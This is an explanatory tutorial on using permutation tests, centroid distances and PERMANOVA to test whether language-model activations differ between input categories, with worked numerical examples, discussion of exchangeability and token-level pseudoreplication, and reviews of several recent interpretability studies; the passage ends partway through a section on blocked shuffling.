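# Permutation tests for categorical information in neural network activations, and their statistical power

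## Background: categories, activations and class averages

A neural network processes each input by computing long lists of numbers called activations. To learn what information a network holds, researchers often sort inputs into categories and check whether the activations differ from one category to another. One simple measure of the difference is the distance between the category averages. A permutation test compares the measured difference with the differences found after randomly shuffling the category labels. If the test doesn't detect a difference, how much a researcher can conclude depends on the test's statistical power, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when one exists.

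### From a prompt to a point

Suppose a researcher has 100 questions about medicine and 100 about law, and feeds them one at a time to a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Software splits each question into tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. If the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, each layer yields 4,096 numbers per token, which can be treated as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The topic, medicine or law, is the class label, which the researcher records but does not give to the model.

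Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied a similar, real case in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*. They used Gemma-3-27B-PT, a Google model with 62 transformer blocks and a residual stream 5,376 numbers wide. They recorded the stream at the input and after every block, giving 63 recordings per text. The texts were 51 short descriptions of depressive symptoms, which psychiatrists had sorted into mood, bodily and suicidal symptoms.

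A question of twenty tokens produces twenty activation vectors at each layer, but the analysis uses one per question. *Beyond Language* (2026) keeps the last token's vector, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that vector can depend on the whole input. Zhu and colleagues average the vectors over the tokens, after discarding the special marker at the start of the text, where transformers tend to produce abnormally large values. Either method turns the 200 questions into 200 points at each layer, 100 with each label.

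### Centroids and directions

The centroid of a class is the average of its activation vectors. For n medical questions with vectors x₁, …, xₙ it is

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

taken coordinate by coordinate, so the centroid is itself a list of 4,096 numbers. The centroid separation is the straight-line distance between two centroids. To get it, one subtracts the legal centroid from the medical one, squares each of the 4,096 differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

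‖m_med − m_law‖ = √( Σⱼ (m_med,ⱼ − m_law,ⱼ)² ).

The true separation is the value the researcher would get from infinitely many questions of each kind. The researcher wants to know this value but can only measure the observed separation, which is computed from 200 questions and includes sampling noise.

Averages are a natural first place to look because, according to one hypothesis, networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits the current form of this idea to Elhage and colleagues in 2022, and uses "feature" broadly to mean any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of different cats, which all score high on features such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness",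 so their activation vectors lie near one another and form a "cat" region.

Suppose the model has a "medical" direction, and medical questions score on average 5 units higher along it than legal questions do. Individual questions also vary in length, tone, difficulty and other ways. If that variation is unrelated to the topic, it mostly cancels when we average the questions in each class. The 5-unit shift remains because medical questions tend to share it. With enough questions, the line from the legal centroid to the medical centroid therefore points along the medical direction.

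Researchers already use centroids to compare categories. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* averages the residual-stream activations of up to 1,000 training prompts per category, harmful and safe, and defines a harmfulness direction as the vector from the safe centroid to the harmful one. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) uses the distance between the centroids of conventional and idiomatic sentences at each layer as a measure of how separable the two kinds are.

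Under the hypothesis, the centroid is only a good first guess. According to the survey, "feature" is hard to define. Two classes can also differ even when their averages are the same.

### Why a nonzero distance proves nothing by itself

If we split only the 100 medical questions at random into two halves of 50, the true separation between the halves is zero, because both contain the same kind of question. Their centroids will still differ, because each half happens to contain a different mix of long and short, blunt and chatty questions.

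These chance differences are small in any one dimension, but they add up over 4,096 dimensions because the distance formula squares them, so they cannot cancel. In an idealised case, every coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. With 50 questions in each half, the two half-averages then typically differ by about 0.2 in any single coordinate, and the centroids lie about 12.8 units apart over all 4,096. With 500 questions in each half, the distance would fall to about 4. So a researcher who finds medical and legal centroids 13 units apart, with 50 questions of each kind, may be seeing only chance variation.

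A fixed threshold would not help much, because the coordinates of real activations do not vary independently and the pattern of their variation changes from layer to layer. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a different statistic based on angles, the range of values produced by shuffling the labels grew with depth in some models and shrank in another. A threshold that suits layer 5 can therefore be badly wrong at layer 30, so the researcher needs to compute one from the activations under study by shuffling their labels.

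### What a test can get wrong

The null hypothesis is the claim that the researcher tries to rule out. In the example, it is that the activation vectors of medical and legal questions come from the same distribution, so the labels carry no information about them. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a separation at least as large as the observed one. A p-value of 0.01 means that a separation at least this large would occur about one time in a hundred if the null hypothesis were true. It is often misread as a 1% chance that the null hypothesis is true.

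Before looking at the data, the researcher picks a significance level, often 0.05, and calls the result significant if the p-value is at or below it. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, and a valid test at the 0.05 level produces one in at most 5% of such cases. A false negative is a non-significant result when the classes do differ.

The significance level limits the rate of false positives but not the rate of false negatives. Power is one minus the probability of a false negative. It depends on the size of the true separation, how widely the points scatter and how many questions the researcher has, so a test's power has to be stated for a separation of a given size. A design with 80% power for a separation of 5 units would miss a separation of that size in one study out of five, and could miss a separation of 1 unit nearly every time.

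### Where the method came from

The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the logic of permutation tests in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), using the example of a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had been poured into a cup first. She gets eight cups, four of each kind, and has to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who tastes no difference has a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right four. If she picks all four correctly, the p-value is therefore about 0.014. Calculating it only requires counting the possible arrangements of the labels, without assuming that the noise follows a normal distribution or any other formula. E. J. G. Pitman developed permutation tests for comparing samples, for correlation and for the analysis of variance in papers published in 1937 and 1938. Counting every arrangement was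 impractical for all but small data sets until fast computers became cheap, in the 1980s and after.

Ecologists then extended the idea to data with many dimensions. Counts of a hundred species at each of thirty sites suit the classical tests badly because they have many columns, many zeros and a distribution far from normal. Marti Anderson's 2001 method, now known as PERMANOVA, needs only the distances between observations. It computes a pseudo-F, the ratio of between-class to within-class variation, and tests its significance by shuffling the labels. Zhu and colleagues applied this test at every layer of Gemma. With raw Euclidean distances, the pseudo-F peaked at 6.91 at layer 21 (p = 0.0002), one of the layers where they found no significant difference in how widely the groups scattered. Their smallest group had 8 texts, and the space had 5,376 dimensions.

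In 2003 Polina Golland and Bruce Fischl proposed a permutation test for classifiers in brain imaging. The test shuffles the labels, retrains the classifier on the shuffled data, and repeats this many times to find the accuracy expected by chance. A brain scan contains thousands of measurements and a study may have only a few dozen participants, much like a dataset of 100 prompts with 4,096 coordinates each. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* uses a very similar test, which shuffles the "conventional" and "idiomatic" labels and recomputes the accuracy of a logistic regression.

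In *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, an early layer-by-layer study, Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019) trained a small image classifier on three data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR10 with its labels randomly permuted. At each layer they took 1,000 images per class and scored how well each of the 45 pairs of classes separated. They built a minimal spanning tree, the shortest network of lines that joins all the points, and based the score on how often its lines connect images of different classes. Unlike a centroid distance, this score has a natural zero, since it is near 0 for thoroughly mixed classes and near 1 for well-separated ones.

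Each permutation test used 50,000 random shuffles and a significance level of 0.025. The tests were for a change in the average score from one layer to the next, or between the untrained and the trained network, and not for a difference between a particular pair of classes. In all five networks trained on MNIST, and in four of the five trained on random labels, training produced no significant improvement in class separation at any convolutional layer (the earlier layers, which apply small filters across the image). The MNIST digits were already almost perfectly separated as raw pixels, with scores between 0.9 and 1.0, so there was little left to improve, whereas the random labels corresponded to nothing in the images, so there was nothing to separate.

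### Three explanations of a non-significant result

A non-significant centroid test on the medical and legal questions has a similar ambiguity. There are three explanations to tell apart:

1. The activations at that layer do not differ between medical and legal questions.
2. The centroids do differ, but the researcher has too few questions to distinguish the difference from noise.
3. The activations differ in a way that leaves the centroids in place. The legal questions might scatter more widely around the same average, for instance.

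More data helps with the second explanation. It does nothing for the third, where the researcher needs a different statistic.

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared the activations of two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large-uncased, on 100 hateful and 100 non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election. They divided the distance between classes by the average distance within classes, using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. For sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare, the ratio was 1.41 in GPT-OSS and 1.49 in BERT. For the tweets, it was 1.012 in both models, and they concluded that separation at the level of averages had collapsed entirely.

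That conclusion seems too strong for a ratio of 1.012. In thousands of dimensions, the distance between two texts comes mostly from the scatter of individual texts, so a real difference between the centroids barely changes the ratio. In the idealised space above, two medical questions lie about 90.5 units apart. If the true legal centroid is 10 units from the medical one, a medical and a legal question lie about 91.1 units apart. Cosine distance behaves roughly like the square of straight-line distance, so the cosine ratio would be about 1.012, the same as for the tweets, even though the centroids differ. Real activations are much less tidy, so this calculation doesn't establish anything about the tweets themselves, but it does show that a ratio of 1.012 alone cannot distinguish the first explanation from the second.

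Ponde and colleagues tested the third explanation. Two classes can share a centroid while their distributions differ in shape, so they ran a permutation test on the covariance matrices, which describe how the coordinates vary together. With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value was 0.025 for GPT-OSS and 0.130 for BERT. The GPT-OSS result is weak evidence of a difference in shape, and the p-value rose to 0.058 when they put a classification instruction before each tweet. The BERT result is not significant, but it comes from the same 100 tweets per class, so it might reflect either equal shapes or too little data.

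## The test step by step: measure, shuffle, count

For the 100 medical and 100 legal questions, the permutation test at one layer has five steps.

1. Compute the statistic with the real labels. Here the statistic is the centroid separation; call its value T₀.
2. Shuffle the labels. The 200 activation vectors stay exactly as they are, but a random 100 of them now carry the label "medical" and the other 100 carry "legal".
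3. Recompute the statistic with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled values, T₁ to T_B. Common choices for B are 999 and 9,999.
5. Count how many of the shuffled values are at least as large as T₀. If the count is b, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The language model runs only once per question, because shuffling the labels leaves the inputs unchanged. The rest of the test is arithmetic on the stored numbers.

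The statistic can be anything computable from activations and labels. Ponde and colleagues compressed the activations to 50 dimensions and used a difference between covariance matrices. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, trained a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. Zhao used the probe's score as the statistic and retrained the probe after every shuffle.

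Retraining is necessary because every step that uses the labels has to be repeated for each shuffle. Suppose the researcher first picks the 50 coordinates (out of 4,096) on which the medical and legal questions differ most, and then shuffles the labels using only those 50. Because the coordinates were chosen to fit the real labels, T₀ is large compared with the shuffled values even if the labels carry no information. Picking 50 new coordinates after each shuffle avoids this problem. Steps that don't use the labels, such as averaging over the tokens of a question, need to be done only once.

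### Eight activations by hand

With very few inputs, we can try every labeling instead of sampling some at random. In this example, we measure a single coordinate on eight inputs. The activations are 4, 5, 7 and 8 in class A, and 1, 2, 3 and 6 in class B. The class means are 6 and 3, so the separation is 3.

As with Fisher's eight cups, there are 70 ways to choose which four inputs to call A. The eight values add up to 36, so if the four in A add up to S, the two means differ by |2S − 36| / 4. This is at least 3 when S is 24 or more, or 12 or less. Four choices of A reach 24:

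- {5, 6, 7, 8}
- {4, 6, 7, 8}
- {3, 6, 7, 8}
- {4, 5, 7, 8}, the real one

Swapping the names A and B in each of these gives the four choices with a sum of 12 or less. These also count, because a distance has no sign, which makes the test two-sided. So 8 of the 70 labelings give a separation of at least 3, and p = 8/70 = 0.114. We don't add 1 to the numerator and denominator, because the 70 labelings already include the real one.

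The result is not significant at the 0.05 level, although three of the four A values exceed three of the four B values by a fair margin. With four inputs per class, p falls below 0.05 only when the classes separate perfectly, with 5 to 8 in one and 1 to 4 in the other, which gives p = 2/70 = 0.029. If class A had been {4, 6, 7, 8}, the next-best case, 4 of the 70 labelings would have been at least as extreme, and p would have been 0.057.

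For 200 questions there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ labelings, so the researcher has to sample them. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces the idea of using a random subset of the permutations to a 1957 paper by Dwass.

### Why the false-positive rate holds at any sample size and dimension

Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the observations are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. (The next section covers when this assumption is reasonable.) Given the 200 activation vectors without their labels, every arrangement of 100 "medical" and 100 "legal" labels is then equally likely to be correct. Each shuffle also picks one of these arrangements uniformly at random. The real arrangement and the B shuffled ones are therefore B + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so T₀ is equally likely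 to hold any place in the ranking of T₀, T₁, …, T_B.

The rest is counting. For a significance level α, p ≤ α means that at most α(B + 1) of the B + 1 values are at least as large as T₀, with T₀ itself included in the count. How many of the B + 1 values could satisfy such a condition? Take the smallest value that does. At most α(B + 1) values are at least as large as it, and every other value that satisfies the condition is among them. So at most α(B + 1) of the B + 1 values qualify, and the chance that T₀ is one of them is at most

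α(B + 1) / (B + 1) = α.

Tied values only make p larger. The argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, the number of questions or the shape of the distribution. A test on ten questions in 4,096 dimensions still has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, though its power may be close to zero.

*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof along similar lines, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves the result for any statistic and any kind of data. Hemerik and Goeman also find a gap in Phipson and Smyth's argument, which treats shuffled data sets like fresh samples from the null distribution. The shuffled data sets are rearrangements of one sample, and the difference matters if a researcher allows only some rearrangements.

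The ordinary test needs no correction because it can draw any arrangement of the labels. Using only "balanced" shuffles, in which each new class contains half of each old class, can make p too small. In the eight-number example, 36 labelings are balanced and 2 of them give a separation of at least 3, so the formula would give p = (1 + 2) / (36 + 1) = 0.081 instead of 0.114. Balanced shuffles leave out the labelings closest to the real one, which also tend to give large values when T₀ is large. Ramdas and colleagues note that earlier work had shown that balanced shuffles can produce substantially too many false positives, particularly at strict significance levels. They give a correction that works for any set of shuffles.

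### Why the formula adds ones

The two ones in the formula count the real labeling, which is one of the B + 1 equally likely arrangements in the proof. Leaving them out gives b/B, which estimates how often a random labeling does as well as the real one. This estimate is sometimes too low by chance, so using it as a p-value usually produces too many false positives.

Phipson and Smyth calculate the chance that b/B is at most α when the null hypothesis is true. If there are no ties, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B, so the chance is (⌊αB⌋ + 1) / (B + 1), where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. At the 0.05 level, this is 9.5% with 20 shuffles, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000.

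An excess of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters in a single test. A more serious problem is that the plain proportion gives a p-value of exactly zero whenever b is zero, which happens with probability 1/(B + 1) under the null hypothesis. A p-value of zero is significant at every level, so no correction for multiple testing can remove it. In Phipson and Smyth's example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene differed between the groups. If a researcher tested each of Gemma's 5,376 residual-stream coordinates the same way, about five would get a p-value of zero by chance.

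Some research on language models still uses the plain proportion. The code printed in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) defaults to 500 shuffles and calculates the proportion without adding one to the numerator and denominator, so it can return a p-value of zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the added ones as necessary for the test to be valid.

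Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) reports that the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso object to adding them. If the classes differ, T₀ does not come from the same distribution as the shuffled values, so in their view it shouldn't be pooled with them. The premise is right, but I don't think the conclusion follows for a p-value, which is calculated assuming the null hypothesis is true.

If the classes do not differ, T₀, the statistic for the original labels, comes from the same distribution as the statistics for the B shuffles. If the classes differ, adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value raises it by at most 1/(B + 1).

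The formula gives a slightly too large p-value when there are few possible labelings, because a random shuffle can reproduce the real labeling. A one-sided test with two groups of five has 252 possible labelings. If none of 100 random shuffles scores as high as the real labels, the formula gives 0.0099, while Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact value of 0.0080. With 200 questions, the difference is negligible.

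### Four statistics with the same p-value

Papers report class separation in several ways, and with Euclidean (straight-line) distance the choice often makes no difference to the test. Suppose there are N inputs in k classes, with n_c inputs and centroid m_c in class c, and let m be the average of all N activation vectors. Three sums of squares describe the scatter:

- Total: SST = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m‖², the scatter of all inputs around the overall average.
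- Within classes: SSW, the same sum with each input measured from its own class centroid.
- Between classes: SSB = Σ_c n_c ‖m_c − m‖², the scatter of the centroids around the overall average, weighted by class size.

They satisfy SST = SSB + SSW. For two classes whose centroids lie a distance D apart, SSB = (n₁n₂/N) D². Two common ratios follow:

R² = SSB / SST

pseudo-F = [SSB / (k − 1)] / [SSW / (N − k)]

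R² is the share of the total variation that lies between the classes. Pseudo-F is the ratio of the between-class to the within-class sum of squares, each divided by its degrees of freedom.

SST doesn't involve the labels, so it stays the same under every shuffle, as do the class sizes. For two classes, SSB is therefore a constant times D², and R² is SSB divided by a constant. Since SSW = SST − SSB, a larger SSB always means a smaller SSW and a larger pseudo-F. All four statistics rank the labelings in the same order, so with the same shuffles they give the same count b and the same p-value. In the eight-number example, SST is 42:

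| Difference between means | Labelings | D² | SSB | R² | Pseudo-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 0.76 | 19.2 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 12.25 | 24.5 | 0.58 | 8.4 |
| 3.0 (real labels) | 4 | 9 | 18 | 0.43 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 or less | 56 | 4 or less | 8 or less | 0.19 or less | 1.4 or less |

With three or more classes, SSB, R² and pseudo-F still give the same p-value. The average distance between pairs of centroids can give a different one, because SSB depends on the squared distances and weights them by class size.

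The equivalence does not hold for cosine distance between centroids, which depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. Cosine distance and straight-line distance can rank two labelings in opposite orders. Suppose two classes are equal in size and the overall average is (10, 0). One labeling puts the centroids at (13, 0) and (7, 0), which are 6 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine distance is 0. Another labeling puts them at (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only 2 units apart but have a cosine distance of about 0.02.

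Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation within classes can also make the four statistics give different p-values, because the scaling changes with every shuffle. Dividing by the standard deviation over all N inputs keeps the scaling the same for every shuffle, so the four statistics still share one p-value, though it may differ from the unscaled one.

Suppose two coordinates each have a total sum of squares of 100. Under one labeling, the between-class part is 50 in both coordinates. Under another, it is 90 in the first and 0 in the second. The first labeling has the larger SSB when we add the two coordinates, 100 against 90. But if we divide the between-class part by the within-class part in each coordinate and then add the results, the second labeling scores higher, with 90/10 + 0/100 = 9 against 50/50 + 50/50 = 2.

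Tests based on cosine distance or within-class scaling are still valid, as long as the researcher recomputes the whole statistic after each shuffle. They are sensitive to different kinds of separation, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the p-values.

### Pseudo-F from pairwise distances alone

PERMANOVA, the ecologists' test from the previous section, computes pseudo-F without locating any centroids. It relies on an identity that the textbook chapter *PERMANOVA* attributes to Christiaan Huygens. For n points with average m,

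Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m‖² = (1/n) Σ_{i<j} ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².

This follows from writing xᵢ − xⱼ as (xᵢ − m) − (xⱼ − m), expanding the square and summing over all pairs. The cross terms cancel because the deviations from the average m sum to zero.

So SST is the sum of the squared distances over all pairs of inputs, divided by N. SSW comes from the same calculation within each class, and SSB is the difference. In the eight-number example, the squared distances add up to 336 over all 28 pairs, 40 within class A and 56 within class B. This gives

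SST = 336/8 = 42

SSW = 40/4 + 56/4 = 24

SSB = 42 − 24 = 18

pseudo-F = (18/1) / (24/6) = 4.5

which matches the table. For 200 questions there are 19,900 pairwise distances. The researcher computes them once, and each shuffle only changes which of them count as within-class, so the cost of a shuffle doesn't depend on whether the space has 40 dimensions or 4,000.

For two classes of n inputs each, the same algebra gives a simple formula. If the average squared distance between inputs of different classes is (1 + ε) times the average between inputs of the same class, then

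pseudo-F = 1 + nε.

In the example, the averages are 15 and 8, so ε is 0.875 and pseudo-F is 1 + 4 × 0.875 = 4.5. For vectors scaled to length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the same formula applies. Ponde and colleagues found a ratio of 1.012 for tweets, which corresponds to a pseudo-F of about 1 + 100 × 0.012 = 2.2 if the ratio compares averages over pairs. Comparing 2.2 with the shuffled values shows whether it is more than chance would produce.

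PERMANOVA needs only distances, so it also works when an input isn't a single point. Zhu and colleagues used it to compare whole sets of token vectors with, among other measures, earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. At layer 21 this gave a pseudo-F of 2.83, against 6.91 for the Euclidean distance between token averages. With distances like this, pseudo-F can no longer be read directly as the separation between centroids in activation space.

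Zhu and colleagues also used pseudo-F to compare distance measures, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the distances. It does depend on whether a measure behaves like a distance or a squared distance. Cosine distance already behaves like a squared distance, and PERMANOVA squares it again. When ε is small, squaring roughly doubles it, and so doubles the amount by which pseudo-F exceeds 1. The study's highest pseudo-F values were 6.35 and 6.37 for cosine distance and 3.66 for Euclidean distance on normalised activations, so the excess over 1 was almost exactly twice as large for cosine. The peaks come from different layers and the study had three unequal groups, so the match may be partly luck, but the extra squaring could account for most of the gap.

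### Two limits on the smallest p-value

The number of inputs limits how small the p-value can be. With three inputs per class there are 20 labelings, and the real one always ties with the labeling that swaps A and B. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, so a test that goes through all 20 labelings can never be significant at the 0.05 level, however far apart the classes are. The minimum is 0.029 with four inputs per class, 0.008 with five and about 0.00001 with ten. If the classes are unequal, swapping A and B would change the class sizes, so this tie doesn't occur, and three inputs against four also gives a minimum of 1/35 = 0.029.

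A p-value depends heavily on the amount of data, so it cannot measure how far apart the classes are. The *PERMANOVA* chapter has an example with three plots in each of two groups. The groups are far apart (pseudo-F = 29.8, R² = 0.88), but the p-value is 0.1. In another example, with 47 plots, grazing accounts for only 5.6% of the variation in community composition, yet the p-value is 0.001.

Random sampling does not solve this problem. With three perfectly separated inputs per class, each random shuffle has a 1 in 10 chance of reproducing the real split or its mirror image. With only 19 shuffles, there is a 13.5% chance of drawing neither, which gives p = 1/20 = 0.05. A second run would probably give a higher p-value, and with thousands of shuffles the p-value settles near 0.1.

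The number of shuffles, B, sets the other limit, because p can never be smaller than 1/(B + 1). Zhao reached this limit in tests on 636 sentences, each labeled with a continuous score and one of seven "state of mind" tiers, from collapse to unity. Zhao tested both kinds of label in five sets of representations, with 200 shuffles per test. All ten p-values were 0.00498, or 1/201, which Zhao notes is the lowest value the test could give.

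The ten results therefore show that no shuffle matched the real labels in any test, but not which result is strongest. The probes' F1 score for the tiers, a measure of classification accuracy, ranged from 0.568 to 0.715, and the p-value was the same for the lowest and highest scores. The tests stopped at 200 shuffles because each shuffle meant retraining a probe on 20 different splits of the data, for a total of 4,000 training runs per test. A centroid test needs much less computation per shuffle.

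Zhu and colleagues used 9,999 shuffles, so the smallest p-value the formula with the added ones can give is exactly 0.0001. They report several p-values as "< 0.0001", but presumably meant 0.0001 itself.

Shuffling can also take a lot of compute because the model has to run again for each shuffle. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model had seen a benchmark during training by comparing the probability it assigns to the benchmark's examples in their published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled orders. They got one p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ from a different test, whose p-values aren't limited by the number of shuffles. They estimate that a permutation test would need 10¹¹ shuffles to reach a value that low.

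More shuffles make the p-value more precise. If a test using every possible labeling would give p, the estimate from B random shuffles has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/B). For a p-value near 0.05, that is 0.015 with 200 shuffles and 0.002 with 9,999. A researcher with a borderline result from 200 shuffles should therefore run more, ideally up to a total fixed in advance.

More shuffles don't add data, though. A million random shuffles of the eight activations would still give a p-value of about 0.114. If the true separation is 3 and the scatter stays the same, the researcher needs more inputs to detect it.

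## Which labels may be shuffled: independent units and confounded categories

The proof that a permutation test keeps false positives to 5% assumes that the observations are exchangeable if the null hypothesis is true, so swapping their labels wouldn't change the joint distribution. This assumption may not hold for a given dataset.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but observations can also be exchangeable when they are correlated. Suppose the researcher picks one system prompt (standing instructions for the model) at random and puts it before all 200 medical and legal questions. The prompt shifts all 200 activation vectors together, which makes every pair correlated to the same degree, so swapping two vectors leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Shuffling labels becomes a problem when some observations resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, and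 the labels follow that grouping.

A researcher who assigns the labels can make them exchangeable by assigning them at random. If a coin flip decides whether each question gets the extra instruction "Think carefully", and the instruction has no effect on the activations, then any other series of flips was equally likely and would have produced the same activations. A researcher can't randomly assign whether a question is about medicine, so for categories like this, exchangeability depends on how the researcher collected the inputs.

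### Twenty prompts are not a thousand observations

Suppose the researcher takes ten medical and ten legal prompts of 50 tokens each, records a vector at every token, and shuffles the 1,000 token labels. Tokens from one prompt share its subject and style, and each vector depends on the tokens before it. Shuffling puts about 25 of a prompt's tokens in each class, so the effects of what is particular to that prompt mostly cancel. With the real labels, all 50 tokens are in the same class, so these effects don't cancel. The real separation therefore tends to exceed the shuffled ones even if medical and legal prompts don't differ at all.

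To see how much this matters, take a single direction in which token values have a variance of 1. A share ρ of that variance comes from differences between prompts, and the rest varies independently from token to token. If the true separation is zero, the difference between the two class means has a variance of

(2/10) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/50) with the real labels, and

about 2/500 with shuffled token labels.

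The first is 1 + 49ρ times the second. For ρ = 0.2 the ratio is 10.8, so the 1,000 tokens carry as much information about the class means as 93 independent tokens would. A test at the 0.05 level then gives a false positive about 55% of the time. The table gives approximate rates for other values of ρ, assuming normally distributed values. The last column gives the rates for a statistic that sums the squared differences over ten such directions.

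| Share of variance between prompts (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent tokens | False positives, one direction | False positives, ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 505 | 16% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 42% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 93 | 55% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 70% | over 99.9% |

More dimensions make the problem worse, because every direction adds its own excess to the squared distance while the chance variation of the total shrinks relative to its size. Longer prompts don't help much. With ρ = 0.2, 20 prompts of any length are equivalent to at most 100 independent tokens.

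The unit of replication is the prompt. The researcher can average the 50 vectors of each prompt and shuffle 20 labels, or keep the token vectors separate and shuffle the labels so that all 50 from a prompt get the same one. If the prompts are equally long, both methods give the same centroids and p-value. There are 184,756 ways to label ten of the 20 prompts medical, so p can still be as low as 0.00001.

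Paraphrases and repeated samples also need to be grouped into independent units. If 100 medical questions are variations on five templates, they count as five units. Ten sampled responses to one prompt count as one unit if the claim is about medical prompts in general. If the claim is only about how the model responds to two particular prompts, each response is a unit.

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, ran tests on tokens and on prompts with the same data. The study asks whether three proposed types of hallucination (false or baseless output) leave different traces in GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters. Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type:

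- openings with almost no content, such as "It is"
- ambiguous openings, such as "She picked up the bat and"
- novel technical combinations, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene"

GPT-2 continued each prompt for 60 tokens, so each type had about 900 tokens from only 15 prompts. Korun repeated this 20 times with different random seeds.

The statistics were single numbers rather than centroid separations. One was the norm (length) of the last layer's activation vector, and two others measured how closely the vector's direction matched the centres of clusters found in ordinary text. For the best match to any cluster, the token-level test found a significant difference between ambiguous and novel prompts in 80% of runs, while the prompt-level test found one in 5%, the rate expected by chance. In other comparisons, too, the token-level tests were significant at least four times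 as often. Rank tests and permutation tests gave almost the same results at the prompt level, with median p-values within 0.01 of each other across all three types.

Korun concludes that the differences in direction are "non-effects". Fifteen prompts per type are too few to show that there is no difference, but the token-level results are not evidence of one either. A prompt-level test can find a large effect. When Korun measured the norms of the input embeddings (the fixed vectors that GPT-2 looks up for each token), novel prompts differed significantly from ambiguous ones in 18 of the 20 runs.

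The 20 runs are repeated measurements, because they all use the same 45 prompts. At the last layer, the novel prompts had the lowest average norm in 19 runs, but their difference from each of the other two types was significant in at most four runs. Korun interprets this consistency as a real effect that 15 prompts are too few to confirm. But if these particular novel prompts happen to produce low norms, they will do so in nearly every run, even if other novel prompts would not.

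The novel prompts also contain rare and invented words, which Korun lists as a possible explanation for the results. Averaging over tokens can't rule that out, because the rare words are confounded with the category.

### Shuffling within blocks

Categories often also differ in length, topic, format or source. Format matters in the depression study by Zhu and colleagues, for example. If legal questions tend to be longer than medical ones and length affects the activations, the medical and legal centroids differ. If a permutation test then rejects the hypothesis that the labels carry no information about the activations, the rejection is correct. But the researcher wants to know whether the classes differ in a way that length doesn't explain.

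The null hypothesis is that medical and legal questions *of the same length* have the same distribution of activations. If it is true, a long legal question is exchangeable with a long medical one, but not with a short one. So the researcher shuffles the labels separately within the long questions and within the short ones. These groups are called blocks.

The eight activations from the previous section show the effect. Class A had 4, 5, 7 and 8, and class B had 1, 2, 3 and 6. Suppose that 5, 6, 7 and 8 come from long questions and 1, 2, 3 and 4 from short ones. Class A then has three long questions and one short one, and every shuffle has to keep it that way. This leaves 4 × 4 = 16 labelings. Three of them give a separation of at least 3:

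- {6, 7, 8} and {4}
- {6, 7, 8} and {3}
- {5, 7, 8} and {4}, the real one

So p = 3/16 = 0.19, compared with 0.114 when we shuffled the labels freely. Class A has more long questions in all 16 labelings, so length alone produces an average separation of 2. The observed separation of 3 is much less surprising compared with that average.

Using only some of the possible shuffles can make p too small, as described in the previous section. Shuffling within blocks avoids this problem because the set of 16 labelings is the same whichever one is real. A set of "balanced" shuffles would change with the real labeling, because the researcher defines them by comparison with it.

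### Sentences, word lengths and model families as blocks

In *ParaGeo*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) used sentences as blocks. They had GLM-4-Voice, a language model that produces speech, say eight sentences in 80 styles each, such as "high pitch" or "sarcastic tone". Of the 640 planned recordings, 590 were usable. They played each recording back to the model with a fixed instruction and averaged the model's vectors for the audio. They subtracted each sentence's average to remove the effect of its wording. They also compressed the resulting vectors to 16 dimensions without using the style labels.

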